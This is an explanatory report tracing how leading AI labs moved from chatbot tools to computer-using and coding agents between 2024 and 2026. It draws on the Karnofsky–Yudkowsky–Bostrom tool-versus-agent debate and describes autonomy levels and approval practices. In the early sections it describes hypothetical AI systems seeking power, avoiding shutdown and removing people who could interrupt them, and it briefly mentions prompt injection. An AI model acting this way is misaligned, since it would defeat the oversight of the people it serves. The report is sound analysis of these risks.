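# How the leading AI labs moved from chatbots to agents, 2024–2026, and what it says about cautious developers

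## The expectation that careful developers would build tools and leave agents to others

Writers on AI risk distinguish between tools and agents. A *tool AI* answers, predicts or advises and leaves every action to a person. An *agent* receives a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out, in software or in the physical world. For example, a tool might recommend a flight, and a person could notice that the connection is too tight before paying. An agent would choose and book the flight itself, so the ticket would already be bought when the person noticed the problem.

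The flight-booking assistant is only *weakly agentic*. It pursues a bounded task that a user has set, has no lasting goals of its own, and stops once it has the ticket. A *strongly agentic* system plans over long periods toward its own objectives and understands how power (money, computers, access, the ability to avoid shutdown) would help it achieve them. Arguments that an AI system might cause a catastrophe against its makers' wishes are mostly about strongly agentic systems.

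Until late 2024, the best-known products of the leading labs (the developers of the most capable models, here mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) were chatbots, which were mostly tools rather than agents. Over the next two years, the same companies released systems that operate computers, browse the web, and write and run code with little supervision. These releases challenge an old expectation that careful leading developers would keep to tools and someone less careful would build the dangerous agents. That expectation grew out of a debate in 2012.

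### Karnofsky's case for tools

By 2012, people had repeatedly asked GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to assess the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then GiveWell's co-executive director, declined to recommend it. One of his main objections was that the institute took for granted that an artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way), would be an agent.

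Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. The program considers many routes, scores each one on distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. He then described tools and agents as two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including A, its probable effects, and other actions that score well, whereas the agent executes A. Programmers can choose either version wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all existing software. He concluded that people should picture advanced AI as a tool-AGI by default, and that it would be far safer than an agent.

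Some people told Karnofsky that AGI would come from software rewriting its own code, and that this process must end in an agent. He answered that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield another tool. Others pointed out that a tool needs data, and that gathering data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky defined a tool as something that takes its data as fixed but can recommend that people collect more. People could then give the tool more freedom step by step, skipping their own review wherever experience had shown it to be unnecessary.

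The most relevant reply here was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and get ahead of other teams. Karnofsky did not deny that this could happen. He said that a programmer who did it would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and would be unlikely to slow down to apply anyone's theory of safe goals. He thought the sensible precaution was security against people launching unsafe agents. This is the closest the early literature comes to describing a division of labour in which careful people run the tool and reckless people release the agent. But Karnofsky was describing a hypothetical programmer, and he did not forecast which companies would lead the field or what they would sell.

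### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He allowed that tools might turn out to be the right approach, but disputed that it was simple, or so obvious that a research institute should be embarrassed not to have discussed it.

Yudkowsky's technical complaint was about the harmless-sounding second step, in which the tool reports its plan. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommended a pawn move, the true answer would be a search tree with billions of branches. A person cannot check that, so the designers will want to require plans that people can understand. The program then has to model its user and choose explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs, which creates new ways to fail. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the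 cheapest way to be rid of a disease and the system replies that death is near and certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The system was only allowed to talk, yet its forecast was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost.

In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a procedure built on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. A program would compute the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but contain no code for carrying it out. People would inspect the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. Once the program had reliably produced safe policies, he wrote, "more automation may be called for." Yudkowsky replied that the first step fails because AIXI's equations can express goals only about the system's own sensory input, so nobody can yet use them to specify a goal about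 the outside world.

Yudkowsky also observed that most software acts without human approval, a point that has held up better than the mathematics. A computer reallocates its memory without a pop-up window, a car adjusts its fuel mix unprompted, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Getting human advice takes time, and engineers remove that step when it adds too little. He noted that AI programmers were already more excited by self-driving cars than by better maps. These examples are weaker evidence against Karnofsky's position than they seem, because the engineers of a fuel-injection system decided in advance nearly everything it can do. But they do show that builders will drop human approval to save time and money, even when they have no desire for power.

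Yudkowsky listed people then running serious AGI projects who did not regard tool AI as the obvious answer. One was Demis Hassabis, who now heads Google DeepMind.

### Bostrom on tools

Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the proposal critically and at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compared four types of system. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next. A sovereign acts in the world on an open-ended mandate. A tool is not intended to show goal-directed behaviour.

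Bostrom argued that ordinary software is a poor model for a safe superintelligence because its safety comes largely from its weakness. Programs fail to do what their programmers intended all the time, but the failures stay small because the programs can do so little. He also argued that a collection of narrow programs cannot replace general intelligence, because an economy contains too many tasks and keeps producing new ones. A useful general tool must find its own solutions. In the extreme case, a programmer specifies only what counts as success, and the machine searches for a way to achieve it.

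Such a search can go wrong in two ways. First, the solution may meet the stated criterion in a way nobody wanted, and it will cause harm whether a person or a machine carries it out. Second, the search may start to control its own operation, including what data it gathers and how it uses its computing power. A strong enough process could then find a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and removing the people who might interrupt it. To show how strange solutions can get, Bostrom described an experiment in which researchers ran an evolutionary search for a circuit that would oscillate, without providing a capacitor, which they thought was indispensable. The winning design had turned the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby personal computers.

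Bostrom's conclusion goes against the idea that caution favours tools. If a powerful search may produce agent-like behaviour that nobody planned, it may be better to build an agent deliberately and keep its values separate from its beliefs, so that the designers know where to find the criteria it will act on. Bostrom still saw advantages in oracles, which people can confine more easily than anything that acts, and he left open which kind of system is safest overall. The argument for deliberate agents also depends on a design that today's models do not have. Developers train them on data and feedback rather than writing their values into a separate component, so even the makers of a deliberately built agent have no such component in which to look up its goals.

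### Why it matters who builds the agents

The expectation about careful leaders does its work inside a larger argument. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of the case for catastrophic risk, set out the usual reasoning. Some subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. A capable system with goals therefore has reason to seek power, and if it obtains enough, people may lose control. They pointed out that the whole chain presupposes systems that have goals and can pursue them, an assumption that may deserve more scrutiny than it gets. (Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, has given a more exact list of the properties a dangerous system would need.)

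If the assumption is right, a world whose best AI systems are tools looks fairly safe. People could still misuse the tools or follow bad advice from them, but the tools would not seek power themselves.

Building only tools offers limited reassurance, because tools can help people build agents. Bales and colleagues noted two links between rapid AI progress and power-seeking. An agent might improve itself in pursuit of its goals, or people might use AI to speed up AI research until they produce a very capable system that nobody intended to be dangerous. The second could begin without an agent. A lab could sell a tool that only gives advice, and if the tool were good enough at designing experiments and writing training code, every subscriber could do AI research faster. Bostrom had earlier singled out automated software development as enormously useful and, for the same reason, a possible trigger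 for runaway improvement.

Karnofsky's two instruction sets have a similar implication, though he did not draw it. If a tool and an agent share the first step and differ only in the second, anyone who can use the tool already has most of an agent and only needs to write the part that executes. A forum comment titled *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* also argued that once people have well-behaved general systems, building badly behaved agents with the same techniques is probably trivial.

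So caution among the leading developers does not remove the danger, because the decision to build agents then falls to whichever capable developer cares least about the risk. Bales and colleagues gave ordinary reasons to think that such developers will exist: some people will not take the risk seriously, and competition between companies and between governments rewards speed. On this view, outsiders should worry mainly about the labs behind the leaders and how quickly those labs gain the leaders' capabilities. If the leaders build the agents themselves, that worry is misdirected.

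### The expectation in four claims

None of these writers sets the expectation out in full. The version below is a reconstruction, assembled from passages that imply parts of it:

1. The leading labs are cautious.
2. A cautious lab keeps its systems tool-like.
3. It can do so and keep its lead.
4. Strongly agentic systems therefore come first from less careful developers.

The claims can fail separately. Cautious labs might still build agents because they think that agents are safe enough or that someone responsible should build them first. A lab might also prefer tools and fall behind. Careless developers would then become the leaders, and the fourth claim would come true for a different reason. The fourth claim is about strongly agentic systems, so a leading lab that sells a flight-booking assistant has not yet refuted it.

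The closest argument to the claim that the leading labs are cautious appeals to self-interest. Bales and colleagues reported it as an objection to the case for AI risk: catastrophe is bad for business, so even companies that care only about profit will invest in safety. They did not dispute the motive but questioned whether it is enough, because well-meaning developers may be unable to detect bad behaviour before release, especially if a system appears safe during development and changes afterwards.

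**A cautious lab keeps its systems tool-like.** This expectation has the most support, nearly all of it in the form of advice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the main modern proposal, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One component would generate theories to explain data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and the outputs of both would include estimates of uncertainty. The system could assist human scientists, check agents' proposed actions and block harmful ones, and help people design more intelligent systems. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) opposes systems that can write and run their own code beyond preset limits, arguing that risk to people rises with every degree of control a user gives up. But it accepts semi-autonomous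 systems that leave people some control, a category that would include many agents.

*The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers of agentic products handle risk, also offers some evidence from practice. It found that reducing risk often meant cutting back autonomy, adaptability, tool use or open-ended goals, the features that made the products agents. Caution led these developers to make their products more like tools, but they still built agents. Because the study covered only people who build agents, it could hardly have found developers who built only tools.

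Karnofsky's own position was weaker than the claim. His procedure ended in more automation after enough successful trials, so a developer who released an agent after long testing could say it had followed his advice. Bostrom had denied the claim outright in the passage on building agents on purpose. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies it on different grounds, arguing that engineers cannot choose docile tools merely by wanting them, because training for effectiveness tends to produce more driven, agent-like systems.

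The expectation assumed that a careful developer could build tools, leave agents to others, and keep its lead. Karnofsky believed that a tool-AGI would be extraordinarily useful, and Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that advanced AI without goals of its own was both possible and desirable. Neither showed that a company selling such systems would stay ahead of one selling agents. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the best-known argument against the assumption, held that agents would be more intelligent and worth more money. A short 2014 post, *Tools want to become agents*, argued that when someone asks a capable tool for the best plan, the most valuable resource available may be the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

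**Strongly agentic systems therefore come first from less careful developers.** Besides Karnofsky's remark about greed, the closest statement of this is in *AI may pursue goals*, an AISafety.info explainer for general readers. It says that even if most AI systems stay non-agentic, some people will create agents for their own reasons, such as wanting to create a new species, or "for the heck of it". The explainer thus claims that someone will build agents, but says little about who will build them first. Its two examples of existing, increasingly agent-like systems both come from leading labs: OpenAI's Operator, which clicks and types in a web browser, and Anthropic's computer-use feature for its chatbot Claude.

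In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues also wrote that the leading companies were focused on building generalist agents. They agreed that less cautious developers make accidents more likely, and named competitive pressure as one reason developers become less cautious. In their account, this pressure also affects the leading companies, so the same company may be careful at some points in the race and careless at others.

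## What makes a product an agent

Whether the leading labs moved from tools to agents depends on how "agent" is defined, and the labs define it differently. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition covers systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes both to show that the word still has no standard meaning. A script that renames files overnight would arguably meet OpenAI's definition, because it does the work on its own, but not Anthropic's, because no language model decides how to do the work.

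The mechanism inside the products is less disputed, and one small office task is enough to show it.

### The agent loop

An employee with a taxi receipt on a computer might ask an agent to file it as an expense claim. The agent would do this through *computer use*, which means operating ordinary software by viewing screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. This example is invented, but the mechanics follow *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers.

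The model takes in text and images and produces text. It doesn't operate the computer directly. A second program, the *scaffold*, gives it the employee's request and a list of actions it can select, such as taking a screenshot, clicking, typing, scrolling or waiting. The model usually selects a screenshot first, and the scaffold takes one and sends it back.

The screenshot shows a form with boxes for the date, the amount and a project code. The model replies with a request, such as to click 640 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 310 from the top. A single request can include several actions, such as clicking on the amount box, typing 48.00 and taking another screenshot. The scaffold runs them in order and returns the results, and the model replies with its next request. This cycle of observing and acting is the *agent loop*.

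Suppose the page shifts just before the click, and the 48.00 lands in the box for the project code. No error message appears, because the click and the typing both worked. The model has to detect the misplaced figure in the next screenshot, delete it and try again. When an action fails outright, the scaffold reports the failure and skips the rest of the batch, since later actions usually depend on earlier ones. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes continues without checking that an action succeeded, and suggests instructing it to examine a screenshot after every step.

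Once the form is complete, only the Submit button remains. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide advises developers to let an agent do as much safe work as it can and have it ask permission immediately before a risky step. Submitting something to a third party on the user's behalf always requires new approval, so the agent describes the claim and waits. The employee agrees, the model requests the click, and the next screenshot shows a receipt number. The model then replies in ordinary text without requesting any action, and the scaffold treats the task as finished. The scaffold also stops after a fixed number of rounds, ten in Anthropic's sample code, in case the model never finishes.

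The loop itself doesn't guarantee the pause before Submit. OpenAI trained its browser agent, Operator, to ask for confirmation. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that across 607 test tasks, the agent asked in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it. A scaffold can enforce the pause instead, but it must check each action before running it, because a single batch of actions could fill in the form and submit it.

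This arrangement closely resembles Karnofsky's two sets of instructions, with the model as the tool and the scaffold as the part that executes. Anthropic's simplified version of the loop takes about twenty lines of code, not counting the code that moves the mouse. If the scaffold displayed each proposed click and left the employee to make it, the same model would serve as a tool.

### How models learn to use a computer

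In *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, a programmer's account from launch day, Willison (2024) identified giving screen coordinates as the most important new ability. Previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably give the position of a button in a screenshot, so they could not reliably click it.

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, published in October 2024, describes how the company trained Claude to use a computer. The training built on Claude's existing ability to use software tools and interpret images. Claude then had to learn to count pixels accurately to know how far to move the cursor. It practised on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and the researchers gave it no internet access during training for safety reasons. They were surprised by how quickly the skill generalised. Claude could turn a written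 request into a series of steps on a computer, and it corrected itself and retried when something blocked it.

Willison's first test fits that account. Claude opened a web browser, found Willison's website and searched it for pelicans, all on the first attempt. But one easy search is weak evidence of general skill. Anthropic openly reported Claude's failures. Claude saw the screen as a series of screenshots and could miss a notification that appeared between them. While staff were filming demonstrations, it accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it abandoned a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

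OpenAI gave more detail about its method in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which describes the model behind Operator as combining the vision abilities of GPT-4o, an existing model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. According to OpenAI, supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples, taught it to read a screen and click accurately, while reinforcement learning taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to surprises. The training data included demonstrations of people solving tasks on a computer. On the expense form, imitation would teach a model where the amount box is, and trial and error would teach it what to do when the figure lands somewhere else.

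This training starts to weaken the comparison with Karnofsky's tool. A route planner is the same program whether or not anybody drives the route, but a computer-use model has practised acting and responding to the consequences. It has also learned to click at exact coordinates, a skill with few uses beyond operating a computer. A lab that trains a model this way has chosen to build most of an agent, even if it leaves the scaffold to its customers.

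### Why coding agents are different

A *coding agent* reads, edits, runs and tests code, either in a developer's own files or on a hosted machine. It uses the same loop, but it mostly sends typed commands and reads text in return, which avoids many of the problems of working through a screen. OpenAI found that Operator got characters wrong in long password-like strings because it read them off the screen when it could have copied and pasted them. Operator also made frequent mistakes when editing code in an ordinary text editor.

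Automatic feedback matters more. In programming, it can come from tests, which are small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes a coding agent that was trained with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks and can run tests repeatedly until they pass. Each task took 1 to 30 minutes in an isolated environment that initially had no internet access. The agent cited its test results and command logs so that users could trace what it had done.

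The expense agent has nothing comparable. A form with the wrong date can look as complete as a correct one. Tests have limits too. A passing result shows only that the code does what the test checks, and OpenAI told users to review all the agent's code themselves before using it. Even so, easy checking helps explain where agents caught on first. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions Claude requested through the company's public programming interface. The company suggested that law, medicine and finance might adopt agents more slowly because checking work in those fields can take significant effort.

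### Four criteria and five levels

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a rule for which products to include in a survey of agents. They declined to choose among existing definitions and instead drew four properties from earlier work, all of which a system had to have:

- Autonomy: the system can do most of a task independently, with the user at least sharing the planning and the work.
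- Goal complexity: it can take a high-level request, break it into parts, and reliably make at least three tool calls (requests to use a piece of software) on its own.
- Environmental interaction: it can choose its tools and change things on a computer, as well as talk to the user.
- Generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

The expense agent meets the Index's criteria. It plans from a one-sentence request, makes many tool calls, changes a record in the employer's system, and could probably handle a hotel bill too. However, the bar for goal complexity is low. Three tool calls are enough, so taking a screenshot, clicking and typing would meet it, though that is much simpler than the Index's own example of a complex goal, "make money".

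The autonomy criterion uses a scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). They defined autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and named each level after the role left to the user. (Engineers have used such scales for decades, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea equipment.) To show that the level is a choice, they imagined an agent that always had the same model, tools and computer, and always received the same request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

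| Level: the user's role | What happens with the request | Systems that Feng and colleagues placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1: operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2: collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over at any time. | OpenAI's Operator |
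| 3: consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4: approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a yes. | Devin, Manus |
| 5: observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its log or switch it off. | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues distinguished autonomy from agency, which they took to be the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their account, agency grows with the tools available. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps consulting its user has more agency and less autonomy.

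If autonomy is a design decision, a cautious lab could build a very capable model and still keep the user in charge. But the test that Feng and colleagues proposed for measuring autonomy doesn't fully separate it from capability. An evaluator would run the agent alone, add human help in stages until it succeeded often enough, and assign a level based on the help it needed. A better model would need less help, so the agent could move up a level even if the product's design stayed the same. The levels are also a poor measure of danger. Feng and colleagues noted that an agent that can earn money after one click of approval carries similar risks to one that needs no approval.

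### Hard cases

Code autocomplete suggests the next few lines while a programmer types. Feng and colleagues included it in their description of a level 1 agent, but the Index's criteria, which start at level 2, would exclude it. The two frameworks differ only in how they label the software. Autocomplete is a tool in this report's sense because the programmer directs the work and accepts or ignores each suggestion.

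A chatbot with web search is harder to classify. It chooses its own search terms and fetches pages without asking. Staufer and colleagues distinguish such chatbots from browser agents because the chatbots mainly retrieve and summarise information. They would not meet Karnofsky's stricter definition of a tool, because they gather their own data. Reading can also cause harm. A web address can contain private information, and opening it passes that information to whoever runs the site, so OpenAI's guide treats visiting such an address as sending data. Still, a chatbot that searches and then answers leaves nearly all the consequential steps to its user, so calling it a tool seems reasonable.

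Deep research products do the same thing for much longer. OpenAI's *introducing deep research* explains that a user can ask a question, leave, and get a notification when the report is ready. In the meantime, the model plans its search, follows leads and revises its approach. OpenAI's *deep research* system card says the model learned to do this through reinforcement learning, with another model grading its responses against known answers or a marking scheme. This grading rewards a good result and leaves the model to work out how to reach it. Staufer and colleagues rated deep research at levels 3 to 5, and regular chat in the same product at level 1.

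Deep research works like an agent, choosing and carrying out perhaps dozens of steps, but like a tool, it gives the user a document and leaves them to decide what to do with it. It is therefore close to a chatbot for someone worried about what an AI system might do to the world directly, though it is plainly an agent for someone asking whether labs are training models to pursue a goal through many steps without supervision.

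In the last case, no user is present. A company can have each incoming email start a workflow that reads the message, updates a customer's record and sends a reply. Staufer and colleagues found six products that let businesses deploy agents like this, at levels 3 to 5, with no human involvement while they run. Measured by supervision, these are among the most autonomous systems on the market.

But some of them decide very little. If an employee has laid out every step in advance and the model only sorts messages into "complaint" and "order", the workflow resembles the fuel-injection system in Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky, which also acts without approval. If the model reads the complaint and chooses whether to issue a refund, search the records or write to a supplier, it is an agent by either lab's definition. Feng and colleagues defined the user as whoever makes the initial request, which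 is an odd fit here because a stranger's email starts the agent. An attacker could also exploit this by sending such an email.

### One product at several levels

Staufer and colleagues placed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse and act from inside the chatbot, at levels 2 to 4. The interface around it also operates at level 1, so a person can ask a factual question and then use the same text box to make a request that leads to a purchase. Staufer and colleagues warned that users may not realise when a request will have consequences outside the conversation.

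The user's wording can also change the level. One test task that OpenAI published alongside its computer-using model included the instruction "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." A user who writes that is asking for something near level 5, even though the model and the computer are the same.

The best figures on how people use this freedom come from Anthropic's study of Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, users must approve each action. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Some of that gap may exist because people who were readier to trust the agent from the start were more likely to keep using it. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic took this as a sign that they had moved from approving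 each step to watching and stepping in. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

Anthropic concluded that the model, the user and the product together determine how autonomous an agent is in practice. The longest turns had lengthened smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. The data cover one company's product and mostly one kind of work, but the conclusion also follows from the loop's design, because the person running it can remove an approval step without retraining the model.

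We can therefore still distinguish tool use from agent use in a particular run by asking whether a person chose or approved the steps that mattered. Whole products and models are much harder to classify this way, so the claim that a cautious lab keeps its systems tool-like is ambiguous. It could mean that the lab never trains models to operate computers, or that it does train them to but sells them with restrictions. OpenAI did the latter when it made Operator refuse banking transactions and pause on email sites whenever the user looked away. Restrictions built into a hosted product like that are fairly firm. A default that users can switch off is weaker, and a lab that sells the model alone leaves most of these choices to whoever writes the scaffold.

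## What the labs released, and when

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Only developers could use it, and they had to set up a scaffold before the model could click on anything. Anthropic described the feature as experimental in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), admitted that Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. A few companies had already tried it, including Replit, which sells software for building apps and was using Claude to develop a feature that tests an app while a customer is still building it. Some early users gave Claude tasks that required dozens or even hundreds of steps.

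Google and OpenAI followed within about three months. In December 2024, Google announced Project Mariner, a browser agent for a small group of testers. OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan.

By the end of 2025, agents were ordinary products. Staufer and colleagues found that 24 of the 30 prominent agents in their Index had launched, or gained major agentic features, in 2024 or 2025. The figure may exaggerate the surge, because the Index covered products that were prominent at the end of 2025, and in a young market most of those will be recent. It also includes older products that became agents later. ChatGPT, for example, began as a chatbot in 2022, and people were already using it when OpenAI added an agent.

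The table lists the main releases from the three leading labs, with access and approval rules as they stood at launch.

| Lab | Product | Date | What it could do | Who could use it | What needed approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Computer use | 22 Oct 2024 | Operate a desktop through screenshots | Developers | Up to the developer |
| Google | Project Mariner | Dec 2024 | Operate a tab in the Chrome browser | Selected testers | Purchases and other sensitive steps |
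| OpenAI | Operator | 23 Jan 2025 | Operate a browser on OpenAI's computers | US Pro subscribers | Orders, emails, logins |
| OpenAI | Deep research | Feb 2025 | Search the web and write a long report | Pro subscribers | Nothing once it started |
| Anthropic | Claude Code | 24 Feb 2025 | Edit and run code on a developer's computer | Developers, as a preview | File edits and commands, by default |
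| OpenAI | Codex | May 2025 | Write and test code on a hosted machine | Pro and business subscribers | Nothing during the task; users reviewed the code |
| Google | Jules | May 2025 (public test) | Write and test code on a hosted machine | Anyone who signed up | Users could review its plan |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Use a browser and run commands | Paying subscribers | Checkout and other sensitive steps |
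| Anthropic | Claude for Chrome | 26 Aug 2025 | Operate the user's own browser | 1,000 Max subscribers | Publishing, buying, sharing personal data |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Oct 2025 | Operate a browser through screenshots | Developers | Mostly up to the developer |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Atlas | Oct 2025 | Act inside OpenAI's own web browser | Paying subscribers, for the agent | Sensitive steps |
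| Anthropic | Cowork | Jan 2026 | Read, edit and create files in chosen folders | Max subscribers | "Significant actions" |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | Work for days and direct other agents | Paying subscribers and developers | Depends on the product running it |

Other large companies released agents too. Amazon offered developers a browser agent called Nova Act in March 2025. In April, Microsoft began testing computer use in Copilot Studio, its software for building business agents, and in August xAI released a model for coding agents. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, whose agent Feng and colleagues had placed at level 4. Of these four, only Microsoft appears in the AI Agent Index's list of developers. The Index leaves out developer kits and products that only write code, which may explain some of the absences.

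### From developer previews to ordinary subscriptions

The first releases went to developers and to subscribers on expensive plans. Early results help explain why, since they show a product that needed coaching on some tasks and so suited people who enjoy experimenting. In a handful of trials published by OpenAI, the model behind Operator correctly created a grocery list in a to-do app in 10 out of 10 attempts, but found a suitable townhouse in Seattle in only 3 out of 10. It found a London concert hall for 150 people in 8 out of 10 attempts when the user specified the exact hours and suggested checking the site's filters, and in 3 out of 10 without those hints.

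OpenAI then expanded what the agent could do and moved it closer to its main product. In May 2025, it replaced Operator's original model with one based on o3, a stronger reasoning model. OpenAI (2025) noted in the system card (a developer's published report on safety testing) that the new version could write code but had no direct access to a coding environment or a terminal, where programmers type commands. ChatGPT agent, released two months later, had both a browser and a terminal, though with limited network access. It also worked inside ChatGPT, whereas Operator had its own website. In October, OpenAI released Atlas, a general-purpose web browser with the agent built in.

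Anthropic released its browser agent in stages. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, the product went to 1,000 subscribers on 26 August 2025 and to 10,000 on 16 September. All Max subscribers had access by 24 November, and subscribers to every other paid plan had it by 18 December. The company had said at the outset that before opening the product to more people, it wanted better defences against prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or email makes an agent follow an outsider's instructions.

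Anthropic widened access to Cowork much faster than it had for the browser agent. It built Cowork after noticing that people were using Claude Code for work other than programming. A user gives Claude access to a folder and a task, such as turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, reported on 13 January that only Max subscribers, who paid $100 or $200 a month, could use it. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) records that subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got access on 16 January and business customers on 23 January. The same expansion had taken almost four months for the browser agent. Cowork probably expanded faster partly because it shared its foundations with Claude Code, which had been in use for nearly a year. It also worked mainly on files the user had chosen, while the browser agent was exposed to whatever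 a website contained.

By September 2026, Cowork also ran on the web and on iPhones, according to iGeeksBlog's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs*. A user could start a task at a desk and check on it from a phone. By November, the browser agent and Cowork had largely merged. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains that the agent's side panel in Chrome now runs as a Cowork session for most paying customers. Anthropic was also building a browser into Cowork, so users would not need to install anything extra.

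These agents are now standard in paid plans, but not yet available by default to everyone who uses a chatbot. Claude in Chrome requires a subscription, and users of the desktop app have to turn on the connection to Chrome themselves. Large companies have to enable it for their staff. Still, an office worker on an ordinary subscription can now use an ability that required a programmer in 2024.

### From approving actions to automatic approval

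Browser agents took routine steps without asking permission from the start. Even Operator was meant to stop only before something like placing an order or sending an email. Coding agents asked for permission more often at first. Staufer and colleagues found that agents working in a terminal asked before editing files or running commands, while some browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Over the next year, the labs further reduced the number of permission requests and had software do some of the checking.

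Anthropic's browser agent has the clearest record, because the company dated each change. In the August 2025 version, described in Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, users controlled which websites Claude could visit, and Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Users could opt into an experimental autonomous mode that kept safeguards only for the most sensitive actions. From September, Claude could keep working after the user switched tabs and notify them when it needed permission.

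In November 2025, Anthropic let users approve a plan in advance. Claude would propose the steps, and once the user approved them, it could finish the job within those limits without asking again. The same update added scheduled tasks, so a browser job could start every morning without a new request.

A year later, the side panel started in a mode called "Automatically approve", in which Claude works continuously while an automated check reviews each action. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that actions assessed as lower-risk go ahead, while Claude blocks or stops for anything that looks unsafe. The check has access to the latest screenshot as well as the proposed action. Users can choose another mode, which the panel will remember, but those who keep the default now see mainly the actions that the software has flagged.

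In August 2025, Claude would probably have stopped before submitting the claim for the employee's taxi receipt from the previous section, because the form contained personal data. Three months later, the employee could have approved a plan to file the claim and heard nothing more until Claude finished. With automatic approval, the employee might approve nothing unless the check found a problem.

People still make some of the decisions about what agents can reach. A test feature for Mac users connects Claude to 1Password, a password manager. When a website asks for a login, the user approves the request with a fingerprint or similar check, and 1Password fills in the password without showing it to Claude. At its launch, Cowork could read or change only the folders and services that a user had opened to it, though it could delete files within them if told to. These limits apply even when nobody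 is watching each step.

Agents also began working unattended for far longer than the half-hour Codex tasks of May 2025. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable generally available model, Anthropic reports that the model worked on loosely specified engineering tasks for days in the company's own testing. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that the models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Sellers advertise their best cases, so these examples indicate what the models can do rather than how long a typical customer leaves them unattended.

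### From single agents to teams

Labs first used multiple agents by running them at the same time on separate tasks. A Codex user could start several coding jobs at once, each on its own hosted machine, and from May 2025 Project Mariner could handle up to ten tasks at a time. That November, Google released Antigravity, a coding program that gave developers a screen for managing several agents. In the simplest of these arrangements, the agents work independently, so if one fails the rest can still finish.

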